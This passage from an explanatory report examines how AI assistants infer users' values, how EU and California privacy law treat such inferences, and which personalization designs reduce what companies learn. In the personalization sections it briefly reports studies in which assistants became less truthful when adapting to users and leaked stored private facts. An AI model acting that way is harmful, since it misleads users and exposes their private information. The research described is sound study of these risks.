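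The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, goes beyond rules for data. Its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, asks governments to look at whole "infrastructures", including devices, models, cloud services and business practices. The group is mainly concerned that a system which monitors someone's reactions, adapts to them and then monitors the results could gradually shape what the person thinks and wants, even if each recording was lawful. It compares the potential of such systems to that of large language models and acknowledges that many capabilities are still unevenly developed. This approach addresses influence better than a definition of neural data can, but it is much harder to turn into a rule that a company could clearly break.

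### The case for narrow laws

Supporters of neural data laws can reply that legislatures pass them. LegiScan's *CO HB1058* (2024) records votes of 59 to 3 in Colorado's House and 34 to 0 in its Senate. Law Week Colorado's *New Colorado Law Protects Consumer Biological and Neural Data* (2024) reports that five months before Colorado's law, no state had a statute protecting neural data. About a year later, four states did. A radical redesign of privacy law, which Solove considers necessary, would affect almost every company that holds personal data and would face far more opposition.

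Narrow laws are also easier to enforce. A labor inspector can establish whether workers wore headbands without proving what the software concluded about them. In Chile, Emotiv had to delete one man's recordings, and the order was simple because everyone knew which data it covered. Lawmakers can also pass narrow laws early. CalMatters reports in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) that few Californians have ever used neurotechnology, so AB 1883 will take effect before many employers depend on it. Pauzauskie, Genser and Yuste write in *Protecting Neural Data Privacy* (2024) that the technology has outpaced regulation at every level of government, which is a reason not to wait for a perfect definition.

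However, these laws may have passed easily partly because they demand little. Colorado's legislature voted almost unanimously for an act that, on Victory's reading, exempts most consumer brain data. California's bill became law only after losing its ban on inferring religious beliefs. As a modest improvement, Genser suggests protecting any inferences from neural data along with the data. This would give Mara rights over the headband maker's conclusion as well as its recordings, but not over the same conclusion in her assistant's notes.

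## How data protection law treats inferences

General data protection law can cover the conclusions in an assistant's notes, because it applies to information about a person whatever its source. The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Suppose Mara lives in the EU, and her user model contains another line, "values tradition highly", which the assistant inferred from messages about Sunday dinners, a cousin's christening and her grandmother's recipes.

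### Is the line personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Mara's messages clearly qualify, but lawyers have disagreed about whether conclusions that other people draw about her do too.

In *YS* (2014), three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked for the internal documents in which officials had analyzed their cases. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not, because it concerned how the authority applied the law. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his marked script. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Opinions and assessments count as personal data if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect.

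The line about Mara meets all three tests, although one would be enough. It describes her, the company keeps it to tailor answers to her, and it changes the answers she gets. A 2023 ruling about an Austrian credit agency, *CRIF*, leaves little doubt that the line is personal data, because the court said that personal data include information that results from processing, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. The line is personal data even if it is false, since otherwise nobody could use the GDPR to correct a mistake.

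Mara has much weaker rights over the general pattern behind the line. A learned pattern, such as that people who write about christenings tend to value tradition, describes no one in particular, even though the line about Mara depends heavily on it.

### Does it reveal a belief?

The GDPR gives extra protection to special category data, which include data revealing political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. A company may process such data only if an exception applies, and for a commercial assistant the main exception is explicit consent.

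Valuing tradition may be too vague to count as a philosophical belief on its own. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court but whose case law influences EU law, held in *Campbell and Cosans* (1982) that convictions need a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Someone who organizes their life around the customs of their faith would meet that standard, but someone who likes Sunday dinners probably wouldn't.

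A record of someone's values might reveal a belief indirectly. In case C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and the authorities would have published his partner's name online. Readers could have deduced the man's sexual orientation from the name, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself. The Court of Justice held that data count as special category data if they allow this kind of deduction. In Schwartz's survey, one of the three items for tradition concerns following the customs of one's family or of a religion, so a high score also gives some indication of a person's religion.

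The line may be only weak evidence that a user is religious. Suppose half of all users are religious, and the assistant gives the line to 60 percent of them and 40 percent of the others. Learning that Mara has the line then raises the probability that she is religious from 50 to 60 percent. A partner's name is much stronger evidence of sexual orientation. The Court of Justice doesn't require certainty, however. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data about the customer even though the medicine may be for someone else. The Court has not said how probable a deduction must be.

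In *Meta Platforms*, a 2023 case about Facebook, the court also held that it doesn't matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying that its model is bad at guessing religion. Regulators can overestimate such models, though. The European data protection authorities misread a figure from the study of Facebook Likes in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, which say the study correctly predicted whether users were Christian or Muslim 82 percent of the time.

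"Is losing her faith" would clearly be special category data, and "puts family above career" probably wouldn't. "Values tradition highly" is harder to classify, so a cautious company would ask for explicit consent or not store it. A line about how Mara's father votes would be special category data about him, and Mara can't consent on his behalf.

### Lawful bases other than consent

Even if an inference isn't special category data, the company still needs a lawful basis for processing it. The GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. Consent often fails in practice because people can't foresee what a model will infer, so companies have a reason to consider the others. For an AI assistant, the realistic alternatives are contract and legitimate interests.

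In *Meta Platforms*, the Court of Justice held that the contract basis covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, not processing that is merely useful. Estimating Mara's priorities might qualify if she signed up for an assistant that plans around them, but probably wouldn't if she signed up for help with writing.

The legitimate interests basis is more flexible. The company must have a lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and Mara's interests and rights must not outweigh it. Making the assistant more helpful is a lawful interest. It is harder to show that the company needs the data, because it could give Mara a short values survey instead.

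The weighing depends heavily on what Mara could reasonably expect. She might expect an assistant to remember that she visits her parents. In *Meta Platforms*, the court held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to use their data for personalized advertising without consent. By the same reasoning, the company could have a lawful basis for using the line to plan her week but not to choose her ads.

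### Seeing, correcting and removing the line

Mara can ask for a copy of the line, and the company must tell her why it holds it, who receives it and how long it plans to keep it. The company may protect trade secrets, such as how its model works, but it can't use them to refuse her whole request. Her right to move data to another provider is narrower because it covers only data she provided, which regulators take to exclude inferences.

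Correction is more difficult. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate can't correct wrong answers after an exam, because the script is supposed to record what he knew that day, but he could complain if the examiner's comments didn't accurately record the examiner's assessment. A company whose notes on Mara read "the model estimates with 60 percent confidence that the user values tradition" could try to argue similarly that the notes accurately record the estimate, even if she doesn't care about tradition.

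Mara could reply that the company keeps the note to serve her, not to document its software, and that a wrong estimate fails that purpose. A court could naturally accept this argument, but the rulings so far allow either outcome. If the record is incomplete, she can at least have the company add a statement of her own.

Objecting may work better, because she doesn't have to prove the line is false. If the company relies on legitimate interests, it must stop using the line unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. If it uses the line for direct marketing, it must always stop. A successful objection entitles her to have the line erased. It can also stop the assistant from inferring the line again from the same messages, which erasure alone wouldn't do.

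The GDPR also limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. If an employer relied as heavily on a "career commitment" score, the firm that calculated the score could come under the same limits, even if a manager signed the rejection.

### The Digital Omnibus

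In November 2025, the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of two proposals to amend several digital laws. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the proposal on the AI Act became law in July 2026. The proposal on data protection is still pending. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on October 21, 2026, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The three institutions can negotiate a final text only after that.

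The table compares the current rules with the proposal by the European Commission and the Council's position, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes it.

| | Current law | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data in AI training and use | Companies often rely on legitimate interests, but lawyers dispute this | Legitimate interests can be a lawful basis | The same, with safeguards and a right to object whatever the basis |
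| Sensitive data left in training data | No specific exception | Allowed if the company tries to avoid such data and removes what it finds | Allowed only if incidental; the company must delete what it finds |
| Data without names | May not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone | The definition of personal data would state this | Definition unchanged, but a new article has a similar effect |
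| Requests to see one's data | Companies may refuse unfounded or excessive requests | They could also refuse requests that misuse the right for other purposes | Refusing unfounded or excessive requests would become easier |

If deletion is technically impossible, the Council would require the company to keep the sensitive data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

EU governments changed their minds about AI training. An April 2026 draft rejected the proposed rule on legitimate interests, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By June, a draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) accepted the idea. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position.

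In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the rule a "digital expropriation of Europeans", and his organization argues that it would automatically make processing for AI lawful. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects more carefully that courts could read the rule as a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is legal. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, welcomes the rule in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) for removing uncertainty that has held back European developers. By contrast, the technologist Robin Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that such changes mainly benefit large foreign companies.

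Schrems's organization, noyb, seems to overstate its case. KIberblick points out that the legitimate interests basis would still require the company to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. noyb also dismisses the right to object as something people already have, but they have it now only when a company relies on legitimate interests or a public task, so extending it to every legal basis would add to their rights. EDRi's worry is harder to answer, because companies do the weighing themselves and a rule that names AI favorably could encourage them to do it carelessly.

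The exception for sensitive data would hardly affect Mara's line. It is meant for incidental data, such as a blog post about prayer among billions of training documents. The Commission's text excludes cases where a company needs sensitive data for its purpose, such as an assistant that deliberately infers a user's religion. The Council of the EU's June draft also excluded sensitive data that people give an AI system while using it, so the exception would not apply to anything Mara typed about her faith.

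Two less prominent changes could matter more to Mara. If the company sold an advertiser the record "user 8841 values tradition highly" and the advertiser couldn't identify the user, the record might not be personal data in the advertiser's hands. The Council's text would bring it back under the GDPR once the advertiser passed it to someone who could identify her. The Commission also wanted to treat "overly broad and undifferentiated" access requests as excessive, but Mara can only make a broad request because she doesn't know what the company has concluded about her.

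Parliament is divided over the EU Digital Omnibus. The two members leading the work, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand and the conservative Aura Salla, were going through more than 1,500 amendments, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Kaljurand says she accepts no compromises on data protection, while Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda". Their first draft would strengthen privacy protections and drop some of the measures that ease compliance, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, but with so many amendments, the final position could be quite different.

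### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than personal data. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

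The ad about how many more summers Mara expects to have with her father would probably be legal under these rules. It exploits her guilt, but a $60 rail pass is unlikely to count as significant harm, and guilt isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities. A system that used the same guilt to persuade her to take out a ruinous loan might break the law.

Another ban covers a practice very close to value inference. It forbids systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. A camera system that guessed Mara's religion from her face would be illegal. The ban doesn't cover software that guesses her religion from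 her messages, because what she writes isn't biometric data.

The act also bans inferring people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's text doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines limit it to systems that use such data. Under the guidelines, an employer may not infer Mara's mood from the rhythm of her typing, or from her tone of voice when she dictates to her assistant, but the ban doesn't cover analyzing her words. California's new workplace law bans inferring emotions from any source.

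The EU AI Act bans inferring people's beliefs from biometric data but leaves inference from text to the GDPR. Lawmakers had reason to limit the ban, because people can't avoid showing their faces in public, and a ban that covered text could have affected search engines, content moderation and political research. But text is better evidence of what people value than biometric data is, so the ban leaves out the more accurate method.

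The ban on social scoring doesn't depend on biometrics and covers "inferred or predicted" personal characteristics. It forbids scoring people over time if the score leads to unfavorable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. An employer who denied Mara a promotion because of what her private assistant had inferred about her might break this rule. The act also classifies systems that help decide promotions as high-risk, which triggers duties such as human oversight. According to Rijo, the AI part of the Omnibus delayed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

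### California's rule on inferences

California's consumer privacy act explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, attitudes or similar traits, a question the EU left to the courts. An inference such as "values tradition highly" easily fits this definition. In March 2022, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that people's right to know covers inferences a business generates internally, even if it drew them from public records. The business generally has to disclose these inferences but can keep its algorithm secret.

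| What Mara wants | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful basis before anyone infers the line | Required | Not required |
| To see the line | Yes | Yes, if the business uses it to profile her |
| To correct it | Yes, if it is inaccurate for its purpose | Yes, if it is inaccurate |
| To stop its use | Yes, if an objection succeeds; always for direct marketing | She can stop its sale and its sharing for some targeted ads |
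| To delete it | Yes, on several grounds | Perhaps not, because the right covers information collected from her |

California therefore recognizes inferences more clearly but restricts them less. A business can profile Mara without asking and wait for her to object. California's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs but not political opinions. Even for sensitive information, she usually has to ask the business to limit its use.

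### Competing remedies

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt think the GDPR gives people too little control over how companies evaluate them. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they propose that companies justify high-risk inferences in advance. They count an inference as high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputations, or if it is hard to verify and is used for important decisions. A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. People could then challenge the inference.

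Mara's line would be hard to justify under the last requirement, because in the study by Yun and colleagues, the model's answers about tradition agreed with participants' own answers only slightly better than chance. The main objection is that the word "reasonable" does not settle the hardest question, which is what counts as an acceptable basis for judging a person's values. People disagree deeply about this, and companies would write the first justification before courts had to decide. A reliability test also gives companies a reason to collect more data, and it does not protect people from inferences that are accurate but unwelcome.

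The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff thinks the problem starts before anyone profiles Mara, when a model is trained on other people's data. In *Predictive Privacy* (2021), he argues that a prediction can violate someone's privacy if it concerns sensitive information, uses data about many other people, is made without the person's knowledge or against their will, and can affect their wellbeing or freedom. Because no individual can prevent this by withholding their own data, he wants collective protection. He and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier later proposed tying trained models to a purpose, so that a company couldn't use a model built for medical research to screen job applicants.

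This would restrict the general patterns that Mara now has little say over. But it suits specialized models better than the general-purpose language models that now draw most inferences about values, because those have no single purpose. The same model that scores Mara's respect for tradition also corrects her spelling. Regulators could instead attach the limit to each application, but they would then be regulating uses rather than models.

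Alicia Solow-Niederman's *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) argues that American privacy law assumes a simple exchange between a person and whoever collects their data. In practice, one organization may collect data, another may process them, and the conclusions may apply to people who gave data to neither. She wants the law to manage these relationships, including how collectors and processors depend on each other. A regulator could then intervene when a chat service supplies its logs to a profiling firm, without waiting for Mara to complain. This approach is weaker when one company does everything. Mara's assistant collects her messages, infers her values and acts on them, so there is no transfer between organizations at which to intervene.

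Daniel Solove thinks AI inference has made lists of sensitive data unworkable. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues that the law should abandon them and regulate according to harm and risk instead. The ruling in C-184/20 supports his view that the lists are unworkable. If every fact that hints at a belief counts as special category data, so does a month of anyone's messages, and companies would need explicit consent for nearly everything. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) concludes instead that reading the categories too broadly diverts effort from the risks that matter.

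Under Solove's approach, using Mara's line to suggest a restaurant for a family dinner would need little scrutiny. Using it to target her with political advertising would need more, and using it in a decision about her promotion would need the most. The main objection is that harm is hard to predict and often hard to prove. With a list, a company at least has some warning before it stores anything about religion. If regulators wait for evidence of harm, Mara may already have lost the promotion without learning that the line affected the decision.

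## Personalized alignment with and without inferred values

Data protection law mostly controls what a company may do with an inference, but the company's developers decide how many inferences their assistant needs. An assistant can adapt to Mara's values by inferring them, asking her about them, or both. These designs differ in how well they work and how much the company learns about her.

### One reward for everyone

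Developers usually align a chatbot by collecting comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts these choices, and train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, set out the usual formula. The probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

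1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

This is the noisy-choice model with two options and β set to 1. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, that option's chance is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so comparisons can't distinguish rewards of 100 and 50 from rewards of 50 and 0.

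Suppose 1,000 people ask how to handle a week in which a deadline clashes with a family visit. Answer A postpones the visit, and answer B asks the manager for an extension. Of these people, 600 always prefer A and 400 always prefer B. A shared reward model fits the data best when it predicts that A wins 60 percent of the time, which requires A's reward to exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model therefore represents everyone as leaning slightly toward A, although each person always prefers the same answer. A chatbot that maximizes this reward gives everyone A, so 400 people always get the answer they like less. More comparisons from the same population would leave the difference at about 0.41.

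The shared reward also doesn't reflect how much is at stake for each person. Suppose the wrong answer lowers wellbeing by 1 point for each person in the majority and by 5 points for each person in the minority. Giving everyone A then lowers total wellbeing by 2,000 points, while giving everyone B would lower it by only 600. But each comparison records only which answer someone picked, so A still gets the higher reward.

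A reward that depends on the user as well as the answer can fix this. It might give A a lead of 3 for people who put work first and give B the same lead for people who put family first. It would then assign 95 percent probability to each person's choice, and the chatbot could give each group the answer it prefers.

To use this reward, the system must find out which group Mara belongs to. Suppose people who put family first pick the family-friendly answer in 80 percent of similar comparisons, and the others pick it in 20 percent. Before Mara has answered anything, the probability that she puts family first is 40 percent. One family-friendly pick raises it to 73 percent, and three raise it to 98 percent. Three clicks take little effort, but they also produce the line "puts family above career", which the shared reward did not require.

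### Learning from a few comparisons

Real users aren't already sorted into groups, so Poddar and colleagues' method learns how they differ from the choices they make. An encoder converts a few of one person's choices between answers into a list of numbers, called a latent variable. The reward model uses these numbers and the text to score each answer. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to predict the person's other choices.

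In the main language tests, the encoder saw between two and eight comparisons per user. With two types of simulated user, one favoring helpful answers and the other honest ones, accuracy was 50 percent with a shared reward and 75 percent with the encoder. With four types, it rose from 53 to 61 percent. The researchers removed comparisons on which all users agreed, so a shared reward would do better in ordinary use.

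In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested the method with newer language models and found that it could fail without anyone noticing. With four types of user, the encoder gave everyone nearly the same numbers, and accuracy was 57 percent, the same as with a shared reward. The reward model could predict many choices from the text alone, so it learned to ignore the numbers. When this happens, users provide data about themselves but get the same answers as everyone else.

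Their solution uses an imaginary opposite for each user, who makes the reverse choice in every comparison. Training pushes the encoder to give the user and the opposite mirror-image numbers, which it can do only if the numbers carry information about the user's choices. This raised accuracy to about 62 percent with four types of user, but by only about one point with two types. Both studies used simulated users who differed in the kind of answer they preferred. Neither tested whether the method can detect that someone puts family first.

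*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) raises the question of how much personal data such systems need. Each of its 2,830 questions has one answer that meets a particular user's criteria and one that avoids them. The best reward model was Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written both answers. Without any information about the user, it picked the right answer 72 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the topic. Ma and colleagues think this is because personal criteria overlap with what most people want. Differences in general quality may also have helped, because human raters found the wrong answers somewhat less helpful.

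Accuracy fell when the researchers gave general reward models up to ten relevant items from the user's history. When a separate model first turned the history into a short list of criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. More raw data about Mara therefore doesn't automatically make an assistant suit her better. Interpreting the data is what helped, and she might object to that interpretation.

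### Written profiles and past chats

Mara couldn't read or correct a list of latent numbers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses plain text instead. One language model reads some of a person's ratings, such as whether comments are toxic or actions are moral, and writes a description of values that would explain them. Another model uses this description, called a value profile, to predict the person's other ratings.

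The researchers measure a profile's usefulness by how much it reduces the model's average prediction error, and they call this reduction "usable information". On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70 percent of the usable information in the ratings themselves. They were also more informative than demographic facts on every dataset that included such facts, except a US opinion survey where those facts included political affiliation.

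Individual profiles may not always be necessary. On the opinion survey and one set of toxicity ratings, sorting people into eight groups, each with a shared profile, worked about as well as giving each person their own. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that grouping could ease privacy concerns, since a company could store a group number for Mara instead of a description. However, one of the groups in the opinion survey consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, even though the profiles were inferred without using anyone's stated ideology. Under EU law, the number of such a group could count as data revealing political opinions.

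The researchers also warn that several sets of values can explain the same ratings, so the first model may choose one arbitrarily. They suggest that people might do better to create their own profiles, for instance in an interview, and choose what to reveal.

Consumer assistants can use past chats, which takes no extra effort from the user but brings in whatever biases the model has. In Yun and colleagues' study, for example, the model understated how much people valued tradition. An assistant can also adapt to the current conversation without a stored profile. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) compared these options for personality, using 9,000 simulated hotel and restaurant conversations. The assistant either received a label for the user's personality, had to adapt to cues in the conversation, or had no instructions to adapt.

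AI judges preferred the assistant that followed cues in a person's messages to the one that didn't adapt, by 60 to 35 percent, and to the one given a personality label, by 52 to 43 percent. When the label was "disagreeable", two of the three models tended to answer hostility with hostility. Both kinds of adaptation also made the assistant less truthful. The study had no real users, and personality isn't the same as values, but the results suggest that a stored label can add little to what a person's messages already show and can make the assistant treat them as a stereotype.

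### Asking the user

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to learn a person's preferences in five minutes. Some of the 388 participants answered questions from GPT-4, either open questions, yes-or-no questions or invented borderline cases. Others wrote a description of what they wanted or labeled examples. One topic was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

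GPT-4's questions often led to better predictions than people's own descriptions or labels, and participants found them less effort to answer. The questions also brought up considerations that participants hadn't thought of. Someone may not have a view on stealing bread for a neighbor's child until asked, so questions can help people form a view as well as report one.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, ask users fewer questions by learning which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too. Their system, CAPE, learns these patterns from complete profiles of other users. It then asks a new user five questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers, and predicts the preferences it hasn't asked about. In one example, a user who rejects a conversational tone is then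 asked about formal definitions.

The researchers scored the answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. CAPE scored between 77 and 87 in four subject areas. Answers based on the population's average preferences, without asking the user anything, scored between 72 and 82, so the five questions added about 4 to 6 points. The users were again simulated, and the preferences were about how to explain something.

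CAPE also shows that a system can ask users about their preferences first and still infer many of them. If Mara answers questions about five preferences, CAPE infers the others from people who answered as she did. She agreed to answer questions about those five, but she may not expect the system to infer the rest. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a response relies on inferred preferences and letting them correct those preferences.

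A model that asks about a user's preferences badly can give a worse response than if it had not asked. Bose and colleagues report that on the benchmark *PrefDisco* (2025), 29 percent of leading models' attempts to discover a user's preferences produced a response that fit the user less well than a generic one.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman use a chatbot to interview people about their values. It asks what an assistant should pay attention to in a difficult situation, such as when someone wants advice about an abortion, and drafts a short "values card" that the person can revise until it fits. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser for that situation, and the researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph". In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 percent felt that the process represented them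 well.

The method aligns a model with a population, so it isn't enough for the assistant to decide whether to protect Mara's visit. But an assistant could use the same kind of interview to write her user model, and she would have approved each line before the assistant used it.

| Design | What it needs from Mara | Does it ask her? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variable (Kim and Kim) | A few comparisons | Yes, but she can't read what it learns | 62 percent accuracy, against 57 with a shared reward |
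| Written value profile (Sorensen and colleagues) | Some of her ratings | Not about her values, but she could edit the profile | Over 70 percent of the usable information in the ratings |
| Criteria inferred from history (Ma and colleagues) | Up to ten past items | No | Often better than no history, while raw history was worse |
| Cues in the conversation (Shoaeinaeini and colleagues) | Her current messages | No | Preferred to no adaptation, 60 to 35 percent |
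| Adaptive questions (Bose and colleagues) | Five answers | Yes, then it infers the rest | 77 to 87 out of 100, against 72 to 82 for average preferences |
| Values interview (Klingefjord and colleagues) | A conversation about her values | Yes, and she approves the wording | 89 percent felt well represented |

The studies use different tests, so their results can't be used to rank the designs. But when a study includes a baseline without personal data, that baseline often performs well. A company that wants to justify keeping a profile of Mara should therefore show how much better its assistant works with the profile than without it.

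### Limits on what personalization may do

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024). The law sets restrictions that nobody can change. Within these, the company that provides the model adds its own rules, and users can adapt the rest. Mara could ask for blunt advice that favors her family, but she couldn't ask for help with something illegal. The tiers are meant to allow personalization without giving users a model with no limits.

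The third tier works best for values that people state. If the assistant infers that Mara puts family first and treats this as her requirement, it gives a guess the same standing as a request. Ranking inferred values below anything she says would be safer.

OpenAI takes roughly this approach in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding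 of what someone wants.

If Mara tells the assistant to book the evening course, the assistant should do so, even if her profile suggests that she would rather save the money for train tickets. If she only tells it to sort out her week, it may use what it knows about her. It is harder to say whether that request allows it to decline a promotion interview that clashes with a visit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. The Spec concerns the model's behavior, so a model could follow it perfectly while the company stores far more about Mara than her requests need.

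### User models kept on the device

A user model stored on Mara's own computer is harder for the company to sell, analyze or lose in a breach. The General User Model already stores its statements locally. CAPE's predictor is also small enough to run locally. Its roughly 12,000 parameters would take up less space than a typical photo.

But the large models that write the best answers usually run in a data center. Bose and colleagues sent the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which wrote the response. If Mara's computer sends "puts family above career" with every request, the provider receives that line no matter how carefully she stores it. Her computer could instead send only what a task requires, such as "find trains on Friday evening".

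Another option is to choose between answers locally. Ma and colleagues test reward models by having a chatbot write 16 answers and letting the reward model pick the best. A provider could write the answers without a profile, and a reward model on Mara's computer could pick one. This would take far more computing power, and her next message might reveal which answer she had received. It also wouldn't stop the provider from inferring her values from her requests.

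### Inferences the user can edit

Editing a value profile helps only if it changes what the assistant does. Sorensen and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving a language model two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings and asking which belonged together. The model matched them correctly 80 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Predictions therefore depend on a profile's wording in ways a reader can anticipate, so if Mara changed "values tradition highly" to "enjoys family dinners", she could expect different answers.

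Mara also has to notice the mistake, which is harder when the description is fluent, and few people will regularly check a list of hundreds of statements. The assistant could instead show an inference when it matters, such as by beginning a plan with "I've assumed that the visit can't move", which she could quickly correct. Editing still comes after the inference, so it doesn't help someone who objects to the assistant making one at all.

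### Training models to respect context

An assistant that remembers Mara's father is ill should mention the illness when it helps her deal with his doctor's office, but not when it helps her write to her landlord. Monteiro and colleagues cite research showing that language models systematically fail to apply contextual integrity on their own. They do better when a prompt makes them work through the parts of the theory, including the type of information and the recipient.

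Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this kind of judgment in 2025 with CIMemories, a benchmark in which a model has a stored memory of over 100 facts about an invented user. For each task, some of the facts are needed and others are inappropriate to share. The models revealed up to 69 percent of the facts they should have withheld, and the models that leaked less were often worse at the tasks. For GPT-5, the share of such facts that had leaked at least once rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40. Telling models to protect privacy made them share everything or nothing. Newer models may do better, but the rise over 40 tasks suggests that even an assistant that rarely leaks is likely to do so within a year of daily use.

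In another 2025 study, Guangchen Lan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about what a task requires them to share. After training on only about 700 artificial examples, the models made substantially fewer inappropriate disclosures and still did the tasks about as well. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark with human annotations.

These tests measure what a model reveals to others. A model could get a perfect score and still conclude that Mara is losing her faith, store that conclusion and use it in every answer to her. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the inference itself can also violate privacy, so a benchmark that covered the whole theory would need cases in which the model should draw no conclusion.

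### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results:

probability that M(D) is in S ≤ exp(ε) × probability that M(D′) is in S

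A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. For a chatbot, M is the training process and the result is the trained model. D might include Mara's old chats, while D′ leaves them out. To meet the definition, developers typically cap how much each person's data can influence the model and add random noise during training.

Suppose someone studies the trained model to find out whether Mara's chats were in the training data, and initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they were. With an ε of 0.1, studying the model can raise this probability to at most 52 percent, and with an ε of 1, to at most 73 percent. With an ε of 8, the limit is 99.97 percent, so the guarantee alone gives very little protection. Protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers a whole person or only a single message. If it covers one message and Mara contributed 50, the ε that applies to her is up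 to 50 times as large.

Now suppose Mara asks the model for help with a speech for her cousin's christening. The model has learned from thousands of other people that those who write about christenings often value tradition, and it gives a probability of 60 percent that she does too. If the company had trained it without her old chats, the probability would still be about 60 percent, because differential privacy limits how much her data can affect the model. The model infers her values without violating differential privacy because it relies on the message she has just typed, which was never part of the training data.

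Dwork has made the same point with the example of a medical study. If the study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium whether or not he took part. Differential privacy protects him from the consequences of taking part, but not from the consequences of the study's findings about smokers.

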